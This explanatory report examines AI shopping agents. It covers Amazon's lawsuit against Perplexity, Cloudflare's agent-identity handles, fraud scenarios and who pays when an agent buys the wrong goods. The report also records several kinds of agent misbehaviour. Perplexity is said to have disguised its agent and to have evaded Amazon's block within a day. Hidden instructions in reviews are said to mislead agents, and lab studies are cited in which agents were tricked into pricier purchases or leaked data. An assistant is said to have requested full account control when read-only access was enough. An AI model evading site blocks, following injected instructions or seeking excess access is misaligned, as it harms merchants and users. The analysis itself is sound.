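Perplexity also had a practical reason not to identify its Assistant. Ropes & Gray report that it declined to use a User-Agent header that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Papper's case for names assumes that merchants want agents' business and will reward the ones they recognise. A shop that doesn't want agents is likely to turn away any that identify themselves.

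### Amazon's case for disclosure

In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer accused the company of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser (Kaba, 2025). By Amazon's account, the dispute began in late 2024, when Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet in its store and blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

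Kaba argued that a store needs to know when an agent is active so it can monitor the agent and restrict harmful behaviour. He cited reports that attackers could trick Comet into leaking data or falling for scams. He also said Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and didn't let customers add products to an existing delivery.

In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants, and to travel agencies that book airline tickets. It said agents should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate".

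The security argument is the better one. Text on a web page can fool an agent, and a store that knows an agent is present could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order. The argument about the shopping experience is weaker, because a customer can decide whether saving time is worth the risk of a higher price. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and a commercial interest in keeping competitors out.

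Amazon's statement makes clear that it wants to know which visitors are agents partly so that it can refuse them, even if they identify themselves.

### The rulings in order

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both laws concern access to computers without permission, and neither has a general rule on whether software must identify itself.

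On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference. The injunction would have barred the Assistant from Amazon's store and made Perplexity destroy the data it had collected there.

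It never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused it on 17 March, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Perplexity then argued on appeal that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law against competing technology that their users chose to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a supporting brief with Mozilla and others. Mozilla had an interest in the result because it makes a browser.

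The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August, the day Cloudflare announced cloudflare.pay. Judge Milan Smith wrote that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help. Even if Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, that alone didn't mean it had entered Amazon's servers. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so it couldn't break the law itself.

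The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Soon after the ruling, Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes Amazon's best example, in which a user types "order paper towels" and Perplexity's system chooses Amazon, presents the saved login and clicks through the store. Amazon argued that this user never decided to visit Amazon, so Perplexity must be the one accessing it. The same could be said of the runner, who asks for trail shoes without naming a shop.

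The court turned Amazon down on 10 September, which MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported as a defeat for the company. Amazon lost only over the temporary order, and the lawsuit went back to the lower court.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon also now relies more on contract law and less on hacking law. No ruling on the amended complaint appears to have come out by early December.

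### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see users' passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

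Muse seems to have begun signing its requests about three weeks later, though it isn't clear whether the block prompted the change. Signing them would address Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it would also make Muse easier to block.

### Whether agents have to identify themselves

In the August ruling, the judges decided only who "accesses" a website under two hacking laws, based on the evidence then before them. Under that reading, Perplexity probably didn't commit computer fraud by helping customers use their own accounts, even though the Assistant didn't identify itself. The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide their identity.

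The judges said they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shop can therefore make disclosure a condition of using its site, as Amazon does, and try to block agents that break the rule.

It is less clear whom those terms bind. Amazon's customers have accepted them, but suing customers for using an assistant would be unpopular. Amazon would rather hold the agent's maker responsible, and the amended complaint may test whether it can do so under contract law.

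The result could also differ for an agent that runs on its operator's servers, as the runner's does. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that the opinion encourages courts to look closely at what an agent's provider does, and that past some "currently invisible line" the provider would count as the one acting. An operator that itself runs the browser and connects to the shop may be closer to that line.

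Goldman warns that if every site could set legally binding conditions on how people visit, users would risk breaking rules they had never read. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's plainly stated wish to keep these agents out.

Even if Amazon won completely, agents wouldn't have to carry anything like a cloudflare.pay name. Amazon already knew which customers were buying, because they had logged in. It wanted to know when Comet was doing the shopping, and Perplexity could have disclosed that with an honest User-Agent header or a Web Bot Auth signature.

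## How far each scheme stops fraud and impersonation

Even a merchant that welcomes agents has to worry about fraud, which can take at least six forms:

- A bot claims to be a well-known agent.
- A stranger registers another company's name.
- A thief steals an account or a key.
- One person poses as many customers.
- A malicious page misleads an honest agent.
- A fake shop takes an honest agent's money.

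Agents can't use cloudflare.pay names yet, so the results for them here assume that Cloudflare links each name to a key, as Papper describes, and that merchants check the signatures.

### A bot that claims to be a known agent

Any scraper can copy the User-Agent header of a well-known agent, but a shop that requires the operator's signature will detect the impersonation, because the scraper can't forge that signature without the operator's secret key.

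Shops can't always require signatures. In May, Google was signing only some of its requests, so a shop that refused every unsigned one would have turned away genuine visitors along with impostors.

An impostor can also pick a similar name instead of forging a signature. Somebody who reserves "examp1e", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, could send requests with valid signatures from examp1e.cloudflare.pay. Software comparing the two names won't confuse them, but a person skimming a list of recent visitors might. This weakness comes with readable names, since nobody recognises a raw key. Cloudflare could refuse names that closely resemble existing ones.

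The card networks do best in this case, because an impostor would have to pass their vetting to get a key into the directories that shops check. But many genuine agents aren't listed either, so a missing key doesn't prove an agent is fake.

A mandate specifies the key of the agent that may use it, so another bot can't use it. But it doesn't show the shop whether that agent is ChatGPT. Anonymous credentials don't identify the agent either, because they are designed to hide who is visiting.

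A genuine agent can still behave badly. On 16 October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system that keeps checking whether the bots on its verified list obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks bots to leave certain pages alone, and whether they slow down after a server returns status code 429, "Too Many Requests". These checks should expose a crawler that ignores those limits, but they wouldn't expose an agent that follows them while paying with a stolen card.

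### Somebody else's company name

cloudflare.pay ran into the second problem as soon as it opened, because Cloudflare didn't check who was entitled to a name.

InfoQ collected complaints from Hacker News, including one from a commenter called merek, who found that his company's name and several variants were already taken. "Without domain validation, what is this user's intention other than fraud/impersonation?" he asked. The explanation could be innocent, since unrelated companies often share a name, but that is less likely to explain why someone took several variants. merek had reason to worry because an impersonator was already running a website under his brand and confusing his customers.

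Another commenter, nikolay, lost all interest in the product after missing out on a username. The commenter objected to how Cloudflare ran the launch, saying that Meta had given people advance notice and an equal start when it dealt with reserved usernames.

For now, a squatter can do little with a handle except keep the rightful owner out. The risk will grow when agents start to use the names. Suppose a stranger holds acme.cloudflare.pay and a weather-data company believes the stranger's agents belong to Acme. The stranger could buy data on credit and disappear, and the weather company might then bill Acme or block Acme's real agents.

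Cloudflare's remedy is an abuse form that takes both trademark and spam complaints. Cloudflare can reclaim a name after a complaint, but it doesn't explain what evidence it wants, how long a decision takes, or whether the person who complained gets the name. A later copy of Cloudflare's *FAQ* kept the August rules unchanged, with no domain check.

Ordinary domain names have a more formal dispute procedure. Cloudflare suggests that trademark owners contact the registrant or use the dispute policy of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Cloudflare's *What is cybersquatting?* calls such legal routes "time-consuming". A handle is a name inside Cloudflare's domain, so the ICANN procedure presumably doesn't cover it, and Cloudflare decides alone. That could be quicker for merek, but he would have no published rules to rely on.

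For the domain validation that merek wanted, Cloudflare would give the applicant a random code to publish in the DNS records of a domain such as example.com. Only someone who controls that domain could do so. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already use checks like this.

A domain check would stop casual squatters but not determined ones. Juknys runs Decodo, which used to be called Smartproxy. His *Someone is impersonating our business* describes how impersonators registered smartproxy.org and smartproxy.cn to catch people looking for the original site. Because they controlled those domains, they could have passed a domain check for the handle "smartproxy". The person impersonating merek already has a website and might pass one too. Putting the whole domain in the handle would be safer, because a merchant could at least tell smartproxy.org from smartproxy.com.

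The card networks vet operators before listing them, so a stranger who applied as Acme would have to deceive a reviewer instead of claiming the name first. Mandates and anonymous credentials don't give out public names, so a squatter has no name to claim.

### A genuine page that looked like a scam

The launch also confused Eric Lawrence, who fights scams through his work on the security product Microsoft Defender. He describes trying to reserve his usual username in *Web Security is Too Hard*, which he wrote as ericlaw.

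Lawrence saw a tweet about the new service, went to cloudflare.pay and hurried to claim "ericlaw", which was available. After he signed in with his existing Cloudflare account, a Cloudflare page asked him to authorise an application. This looked to him like consent phishing, in which an attacker persuades the victim to give a malicious application access to the account instead of stealing a password.

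Several things made him suspicious:

- The offer was at cloudflare.pay, not cloudflare.com. Anyone with $20 can register a .pay domain, so Lawrence could have set up cloudflarepayments.pay himself within minutes.
- Cloudflare's permission page didn't seem to recognise the application as Cloudflare's own.
- A green tick appeared beside the application's name, where an attacker could have put one by typing an emoji.
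- The race for names had made him hurry, as scammers like their victims to do.

To check, he looked for the wallet in his Cloudflare dashboard and searched the documentation, but found nothing. He then asked Cloudflare's AI assistant, which requested access to his account before it would answer. It first proposed full control, although read-only access was enough. After he granted read-only access, the assistant told him that the page was an attack, and he reported it.

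After more searching, Lawrence found that the product and the page were genuine. The green tick was a real security feature, and Cloudflare expected users to hover over it for details. He also had trouble reporting the problem through HackerOne, which Cloudflare uses for security reports, because a Cloudflare CAPTCHA there seemed broken.

The assistant may have had no information about a new product, but then it should have said so. An ordinary customer would probably have clicked through without any of these checks. That would have been harmless on the real page, but they could have lost their account if the page had been a copy.

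Lawrence asks developers to host new services on a domain customers already trust, or at least link to them from one. He also wants permission pages to show security details where users can rely on them and to include a link for reporting scams. By 19 August, Cloudflare's documentation on cloudflare.com linked to the sign-up page, so cautious customers could confirm that it was real. People still had to reserve their names at cloudflare.pay, and it isn't clear whether Cloudflare has changed the permission page.

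### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief who took over a Cloudflare account by consent phishing would gain much more once the names and wallets work. The thief could presumably attach the account's name to new agents and spend the money in its wallet. The spending limits wouldn't help, because the thief could raise them as the apparent owner. Merchants would see a familiar name with a year of good payments behind it.

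A thief who steals the API key for one agent's Virtual Wallet can reach only that agent's money. With the agent's signing key, a thief could impersonate the agent at shops until they stopped accepting the key. A cautious owner would therefore keep the two keys in different places, so that a thief who finds one doesn't also get the other.

Card payments have more safeguards against theft. A thief with an approved agent's key can browse as that agent but can't get a Visa payment token without the runner's passkey. The bank can also block the card if something goes wrong.

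Mandates also limit the damage. A thief who has the agent's key and an open mandate for one pair of shoes under $120 can buy only what the mandate allows. A thief who could sign as the user, for instance after stealing the user's unlocked phone, could do far more harm by approving new mandates.

Anonymous credentials are easy to steal and hard to cancel. If somebody copies the runner's unspent tokens, the runner can't ask sites to refuse them, because the system prevents anyone from linking tokens to the runner. The loss is small if each token is worth one free weather request.

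None of the four schemes protects the runner's password at the shoe shop, though Cloudflare's Hashed User ID can help there. Cloudflare describes these IDs as "per-domain identifiers", so the shoe shop and the pharmacy shouldn't be able to match their records by comparing IDs.

### Forty agents and one free trial

Whether cloudflare.pay stops the free-trial abuse that Papper describes depends on the price of a Cloudflare account.

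Suppose each trial costs the weather-data company $5. Someone who runs 40 agents and doesn't have to identify them can take 40 trials, which costs the company $200. If the company allows one trial per Cloudflare account and all 40 agents belong to the same account, it loses only $5.

But the person can open more accounts and get another $5 trial with each one. This is worthwhile as long as the money and effort needed to open an account come to less than $5. If it takes two minutes and the person values their time at $15 an hour, an extra account costs 50 cents.

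| Situation | Trials taken | Company's loss | Abuser's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No linking | 40 | $200 | $200 |
| Linking, extra accounts cost $6 each | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| Linking, extra accounts cost 50 cents each | 40 | $200 | $180.50 |
| Linking, 50 cents each, at most six accounts per person | 6 | $30 | $27.50 |

The table is for an abuser who already has one account. In the third row, linking saves the company nothing and costs the abuser only $19.50, or 78 minutes of work, most of which an agent could do.

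The $5 threshold depends on what the trial is worth to the abuser, not what it costs the company. If the abuser only wants to resell the data and can get $2 per trial, a $3 account is enough of a deterrent. A $100 sign-up credit that resells for $80 would need much stronger protection.

### What it takes to open a Cloudflare account

According to Cloudflare's *Create account*, opening a first account takes an email address and a password, and Cloudflare then sends an email to verify the address. The instructions don't mention a payment card or an identity document.

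Someone who has been a user for at least seven days and has full administrator rights on an existing account can also open up to five additional free accounts. Cloudflare allows one handle per account, so a person could apparently get six handles with a single email address. Getting 40 would require seven email addresses and a week's wait.

Cloudflare has also made it easier for agents to open accounts. On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced an arrangement with the payments company Stripe. The user logs in to Stripe and asks an agent to build something, such as a website, and Stripe vouches for the user. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one automatically and gives the agent a credential. The user has to accept Cloudflare's terms but doesn't have to visit its sign-up page.

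By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending with any one provider to $100 a month. That protects the user from a large bill but doesn't limit the number of accounts. Any other platform with logged-in users can take Stripe's role, so the strength of the check depends on how well each platform verifies its users.

In June, Cloudflare went further and let agents publish software without first signing up for an account. Chatterjee (2026) explains in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent working in the background gets stuck when a sign-up page asks for a browser or a code from someone's phone, and may take its work to a competitor. An agent can now get a temporary account, which Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes unless a person claims it.

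To slow down mass requests for temporary accounts, Cloudflare makes the agent's computer do some otherwise useless arithmetic first. The sample in Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* requires 16 million hash calculations in a row, which should take an ordinary computer seconds. Cloudflare also limits how often anyone can request an account and may refuse requests that look abusive.

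| Way in | What it takes | Can the account hold a handle? |
|---|---|---|
| First account | An email address and a password | Yes |
| Additional free account | A user at least seven days old; five at most | Apparently, one each |
| Through Stripe | A Stripe login whose email address is new to Cloudflare | Apparently |
| Temporary account | A short calculation and acceptance of the terms | Apparently not until someone claims it |

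The second and third answers follow from Cloudflare's rule that anyone with an account can reserve a handle. The Stripe arrangement is older than the handles, and Cloudflare hasn't published a separate rule for it. A temporary account's credentials work only for listed features, which don't include wallets or handles. Someone claiming the account has to sign in or sign up, and it then becomes an ordinary account. Cloudflare doesn't say whether a claimed account counts towards the limit of five.

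An abuser seems to need only more email addresses to open more accounts, and those cost almost nothing. Cloudflare wants accounts to be quick and free for its developer business, even when software opens them, but its identity business needs them to be scarce. It can meet both needs only if it treats a new account differently from a trusted name.

Cloudflare knows which accounts share a user, so it could allow one handle per user or tell merchants when two handles have the same owner. It could also show an account's age, which would let merchants refuse trials to new accounts. If the wallets turn out to require identity checks, merchants could limit trials to handles with a verified wallet. Cloudflare also sells a product that looks for suspicious sign-ups, and it could use that product on its own sign-ups.

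Getting extra bank cards costs more. Mandates don't help, because one person can give a valid one to each of the 40 agents. Anonymous credentials range from weak to strong. A token that anyone can get with an email address is as weak as a free account, but a credential that each person can get only once, such as a World ID, would keep the loss at $5 unless people lend theirs out.

Search Engine Journal suggests that companies ask for the same identification from an agent that signs up for a trial as they would from a person, and put that in their terms. This doesn't depend on any of these schemes, and a company that already requires a card for its trials needs no new technology to apply the rule to agents.

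### An honest agent and a malicious page

Someone outside the shop can also write text that misleads an agent. A review of the trail shoes could include instructions for agents to buy a $110 jacket as well, or to order from another site.

The shop can't detect this from a signature. After reading the review, the agent signs its next request with the same key as before, and a cloudflare.pay name or a listing in Visa's directory would look normal too. A convincing name might even do harm if it led the shop to relax its other checks.

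Limits on the payment are more useful. If the review sends the agent to a shop that isn't on the wallet's approved list, the wallet blocks the payment. A Visa token for one merchant and one amount would also block it if the runner had already approved the real order. If the agent orders the jacket instead of the shoes at the approved shop, only a mandate's list of products will catch the error, but even that won't catch a lie about which suitable pair is cheapest. Anonymous credentials don't help because they cover neither products nor prices.

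Asking the user to approve each order is practical when an agent buys shoes, but not when it buys data at two cents a request. For the data, a low spending limit is probably enough.

### An honest agent and a fake shop

The schemes mostly help a merchant to check an agent. In the last case, the agent needs to check the merchant.

Decodo's impersonators registered their domains to catch people searching for the original company. An agent told to buy from Smartproxy might pick smartproxy.org from search results, and its own cloudflare.pay name would not help it verify the seller. A fake seller might also reserve a cloudflare.pay name to look respectable, since the August rules let anyone with an account take a free one.

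The wallet's list of approved merchants is the main protection in Cloudflare's plan. It works well for an agent that always buys from the same three shoe shops, but badly for the agent Papper has in mind, which tries dozens of unfamiliar data services to find the best one. That agent has to rely on its small budget for protection. A fake service that charges five cents for worthless data will still take five cents from each agent that tries it, and may make a profit because people are unlikely to complain about such a small loss.

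Larger stablecoin payments carry more risk. Search Engine Journal notes that payments through Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway go directly into the seller's wallet and that Cloudflare takes no part in the settlement. Cloudflare could remove a fraudulent seller from the gateway, but it wouldn't be holding the buyer's money.

Card networks have more control over sellers. A fake shop has to find a payment company that will accept it, and a buyer can dispute the charge if the goods never arrive. The directory that Visa announced in June should also let an agent check that a merchant is verified before it pays. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because fraudsters sometimes get merchant accounts.

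Louck and colleagues' experiment showed that a mandate with a list of acceptable shops keeps the agent from paying a fake shop. Without such a list, a mandate is little use, because a fake shop can sign an order just as a real one can. Anonymous credentials hide the identity of whoever runs the agent from a fake data service, but a fake shoe shop would still get the delivery address. A fake service could also keep a Privacy Pass token that isn't tied to one site and use it elsewhere.

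An agent can also be too careful. Lawrence and Cloudflare's assistant both rejected a genuine page because it looked wrong, and a shopping agent that judged shops the same way would reject some honest ones, especially new businesses on unfamiliar domains.

### The six cases compared

The first column covers cloudflare.pay as Cloudflare has described it so far, together with its wallets.

| Case | Account-linked names | Card-network approval | Mandates | Anonymous credentials |
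|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot claims to be a known agent | Good if the merchant requires a signature, but similar names may fool people | Good for approved agents | Partial: another bot can't use the agent's mandate | None |
| Someone registers another company's name | Poor without domain checks | Fairly good, through vetting | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Stolen account or key | Poor for a stolen account, better for a single agent's key | Good: passkeys, limited tokens and a card the bank can block | Good if the thief has only the agent's key | Poor, but little to steal |
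| One person poses as many customers | Poor while accounts are free | Fairly good | None | Good with one credential per person, otherwise weak |
| Malicious page misleads the agent | Names don't help; wallet limits cap the loss | Token limits cap the loss | Best of the four, but misses lies within the limits | None |
| Fake shop deceives the agent | Only the wallet's approved list helps | Fairly good: checks on merchants and disputes | Good if the user lists the shops | Hides the buyer's identity, but not the fraud |

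No scheme in the table does well on every row, but some work well together. A card payment with a mandate covers most of the risks to the shoe shop and the runner. The weather-data company is harder to protect because its sales are too small for cards and its main worry is the free trial, where cloudflare.pay offers only weak protection for now.

### How common these frauds are

Figures for bot traffic are much easier to find than figures for fraud by bots. Cloudflare Radar's figure for bots' share of traffic can't be used to calculate a rate of impersonation, because most of the crawlers and scanners it includes don't pretend to be anything else.

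DataDome researcher Jérôme Segura's report on Muse's signatures doesn't measure impersonation either, since the unsigned requests could have come from Meta or from an impostor. Cloudflare and DataDome both sell bot protection, which is a reason to look closely at how they define a bad bot.

There is even less evidence on retail fraud. Papper doesn't say how many free trials were lost or name a company that lost them, so the $200 in the calculation above is only an illustration. A merchant could measure the problem by counting the trials that came through agents and comparing the share that led to subscriptions with the share for trials people took directly.

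Name squatting is better documented, at least for ordinary domains. The World Intellectual Property Organization handled 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, its highest total so far, and Juknys puts the rise in cybersquatting cases since 2020 at 68%. Juknys writes as a victim, but the count comes from the organisation that handles the disputes. It leaves out squatted names whose rightful owners never noticed or didn't think a complaint was worth the trouble. It also doesn't directly measure squatting on handles. Handles are free while domains cost money, so other things being equal, handles should attract more squatters.

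The best measurements are of how often agents fall for a lie, because researchers can test that in a laboratory. Louck and colleagues tricked Google's agent into choosing a more expensive product in 66 of 90 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate for that set-up is probably between about 63% and 81%. The differences they found between AI models were much larger than that uncertainty.

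The smaller study by Debi and colleagues is much less precise. Data leaked in two of its ten trials, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Both teams are academic researchers who wrote the attacks themselves and tested them on sample agents. They measured how often an attack works once an agent encounters it, but a shopper's risk also depends on how many shops attempt one.

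## Who is held responsible when an agent's purchase goes wrong

When Cloudflare announced its ID in August, Matthew Prince said that linking an agent to its owner would allow "trust, accountability, and real commerce" to follow. The link helps a shop find the account behind an order, but it doesn't settle who should pay if the order was a mistake.

A car's number plate has the same limit. It leads the police to the owner, but another driver may have caused the crash, or somebody may have stolen the car.

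Prince's claim is strongest when the buyer is at fault and much weaker when somebody else caused the loss. If a firm's agents run up a bill for weather data and the firm refuses to pay, the data company needs to know whom to bill and whom to ban.

### Three ways to buy the wrong shoes

Suppose the runner asks for waterproof trail shoes in size 43 for no more than $200, and the agent spends $180 on the wrong pair. There are at least three possible explanations:

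- **Misreading:** The agent overlooked the word "waterproof" and bought an ordinary pair, which the shop had described correctly.
- **False page:** The shop's page said that the shoes were waterproof, but they aren't.
- **Theft:** A thief got into the runner's account with the agent's operator and had the shoes sent to another address.

A cloudflare.pay name would always lead to the runner, even when the agent the operator built misread the request, the shop wrote a false page, or the runner was the victim of a thief.

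Who loses the $180 depends on the cause and on how the agent paid. In the United States, the likely results are:

| What went wrong | Paid by card | Paid by stablecoin |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The runner, if the shop can show that it delivered what the agent ordered; otherwise the shop | The runner, unless the shop offers a refund |
| False page | Usually the shop, through a chargeback | The runner, unless the shop pays up or a court makes it |
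| Theft | The runner's bank, if the payment passed the network's checks; otherwise usually the shop | The runner, unless somebody recovers the money |

The card column largely follows Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks. Chargeflow points out that banks sort disputes by what the cardholder claims, not by what the agent did. If the runner says "I never approved this", the bank treats the dispute as fraud, but it treats "these are the wrong shoes" as a complaint about the goods, which the shop needs different evidence to answer.

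If an agent bought the $180 shoes because of a lie about a cheaper pair, the purchase would be harder to dispute, because the shoes would still match their own description. If the misleading text came from a stranger's review, the shop may have done nothing wrong.

### Contracts made by software

Whoever runs the agent can't get out of a sale just because software placed the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

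The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. A court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The thief's order should fail that test, since the runner had no part in it. An order that the runner's own agent placed after misreading instructions is more likely to pass.

The official comments to the 1999 act treat such programs as tools and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They add that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they leave courts room to adapt.

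The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. For example, someone who accidentally orders 11 pairs from a shop's automated checkout can cancel if the checkout gave them no chance to correct the error, as long as they act promptly and don't keep the benefit. But the rule doesn't clearly cover a mistake made by the buyer's own software, which is the runner's problem.

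### When a payment counts as unauthorised

US law has separate protections for credit cards and bank transfers. For credit cards, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An order placed by a thief normally meets both conditions.

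The misread order probably doesn't count as unauthorized, because the runner gave the agent authority to buy shoes. The runner could instead report a billing error, which includes goods a seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the shop delivered the pair the agent agreed to buy.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. Its protection against unauthorised payments excludes payments by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer pay. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. It concludes that the payment may count as authorised, which would leave the consumer without the usual right to dispute it. The result would be unintended, because Congress and regulators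 wrote the rules for payments with two parties, and the agent is a third.

Arguing about what an agent is may not help the runner. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit called a shopping assistant "a tool, not a person". If a court applied that view to payments, the runner would have authorised the payment by using a tool to make it. If the court instead treated the operator as a separate person, the runner would have given that person access, so Regulation E still would not count the payment as unauthorised.

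Fraud is different because the official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody obtained the consumer's card or password by fraud or robbery. That should protect a runner who typed a password into a fake login page. The outcome is less clear if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the runner's agent follows them, because the attacker never gets the password and the payment comes from the agent that the runner chose. Chargeflow notes that regulators have not applied either regulation's definitions to AI agents.

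### How European and British rules differ

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which are based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they had arranged with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and its record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

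Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. Neither text explains how to decide this when the software misunderstood its instructions.

Both do contain a rule that might help with the filter. A payer can ask the bank for a refund if they authorised a payment through a merchant without fixing the exact amount, and the merchant then took more than they could reasonably have expected. Nobody seems to have tested this on an agent's purchase. The rule wouldn't help with the shoes, because the runner had allowed up to $200.

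The more useful difference is in consumer law. Shoppers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The runner could return the ordinary shoes, paying at most the postage, and nobody would have to find out why the agent bought them. The right also covers stablecoin purchases, though the runner still depends on the shop to send the money back. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

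UK credit card holders have another protection. If a shop misrepresents goods that cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, the customer can usually claim against the card issuer as well as the shop. That would cover the false page if the shoes cost the equivalent of more than £100.

### What regulators have said

By November 2026, no government had passed a law on who is liable when an AI agent buys something on its own, according to Chargeflow.

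In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has come closest to addressing who is responsible, though only indirectly. In August 2025, it began reconsidering who may access financial data as a consumer's representative, and whether a representative must put the consumer's interests first. FBT Gibbons says the answer will affect which AI companies can offer shopping agents, but won't settle who pays for a wrong purchase.

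British authorities have said more:

- In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.
- On 25 March, the Financial Conduct Authority said that it would consider whether payments regulation had to change for agents. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply its existing rules to new technology.
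- In July, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, asked in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents.

Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* says that the government's plan for AI in financial services identifies uncertainty over who is liable as a material barrier to adoption. The Treasury's consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow (2026) found no response to it as of 16 November.

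The European Commission has gone furthest, proposing the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The act includes an article on AI agents that make contracts for consumers. When people first use an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet conditions such as a maximum price, or none. If an agent's provider earns money for proposing a deal, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

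The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the proposal doesn't say who bears the cost of a chargeback. But a record of what the person running the agent chose to confirm could matter in a dispute, because someone who chose to confirm nothing would find it harder to complain that the agent hadn't asked.

### Visa makes the cardholder responsible

The card networks have moved faster than legislators. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for purchases by agents to 18 April. According to Chargeflow, rule 4.1.23.10 in the 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as though the cardholder had made the payment.

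Visa also requires the provider to get the cardholder's consent, buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. If "waterproof" was one of the runner's criteria, the provider broke Visa's rules by buying the ordinary pair. Visa can remove a provider from its programme, but under rule 4.1.23.10 the runner is still responsible for the purchase.

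The rule's reach is limited. Visa's rules bind banks and merchants, and they can't override the US law that limits a credit card holder's liability to $50 when a thief uses the card. Visa also hasn't created a separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases or told banks how much weight to give the new rule, so a bank that receives the runner's complaint has to fit it into the existing categories.

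Some mistakes fit those categories poorly. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* retells an example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and recheck their bags. The ticket is useless, yet the agent followed every instruction and the seller did nothing wrong.

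Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so banks have to work from rules about stored cards and authentication. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says fraud is "reasonably well handled", because the bank that issued the card generally carries the risk when an agent authenticates properly and pays with a token. It finds no new rule on who is liable for other mistakes. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and says it is arguing their side.

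### American Express' guarantee

American Express has promised to pay for some of these mistakes itself. In April, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover eligible cardholders "in the future" for charges caused by an agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card that American Express issued.
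- The agent is registered and uses American Express' developer kit.
- The agent sent American Express a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer had authenticated.
- The purchase departs from that record.
- The customer has first tried to return the goods, where that is possible.

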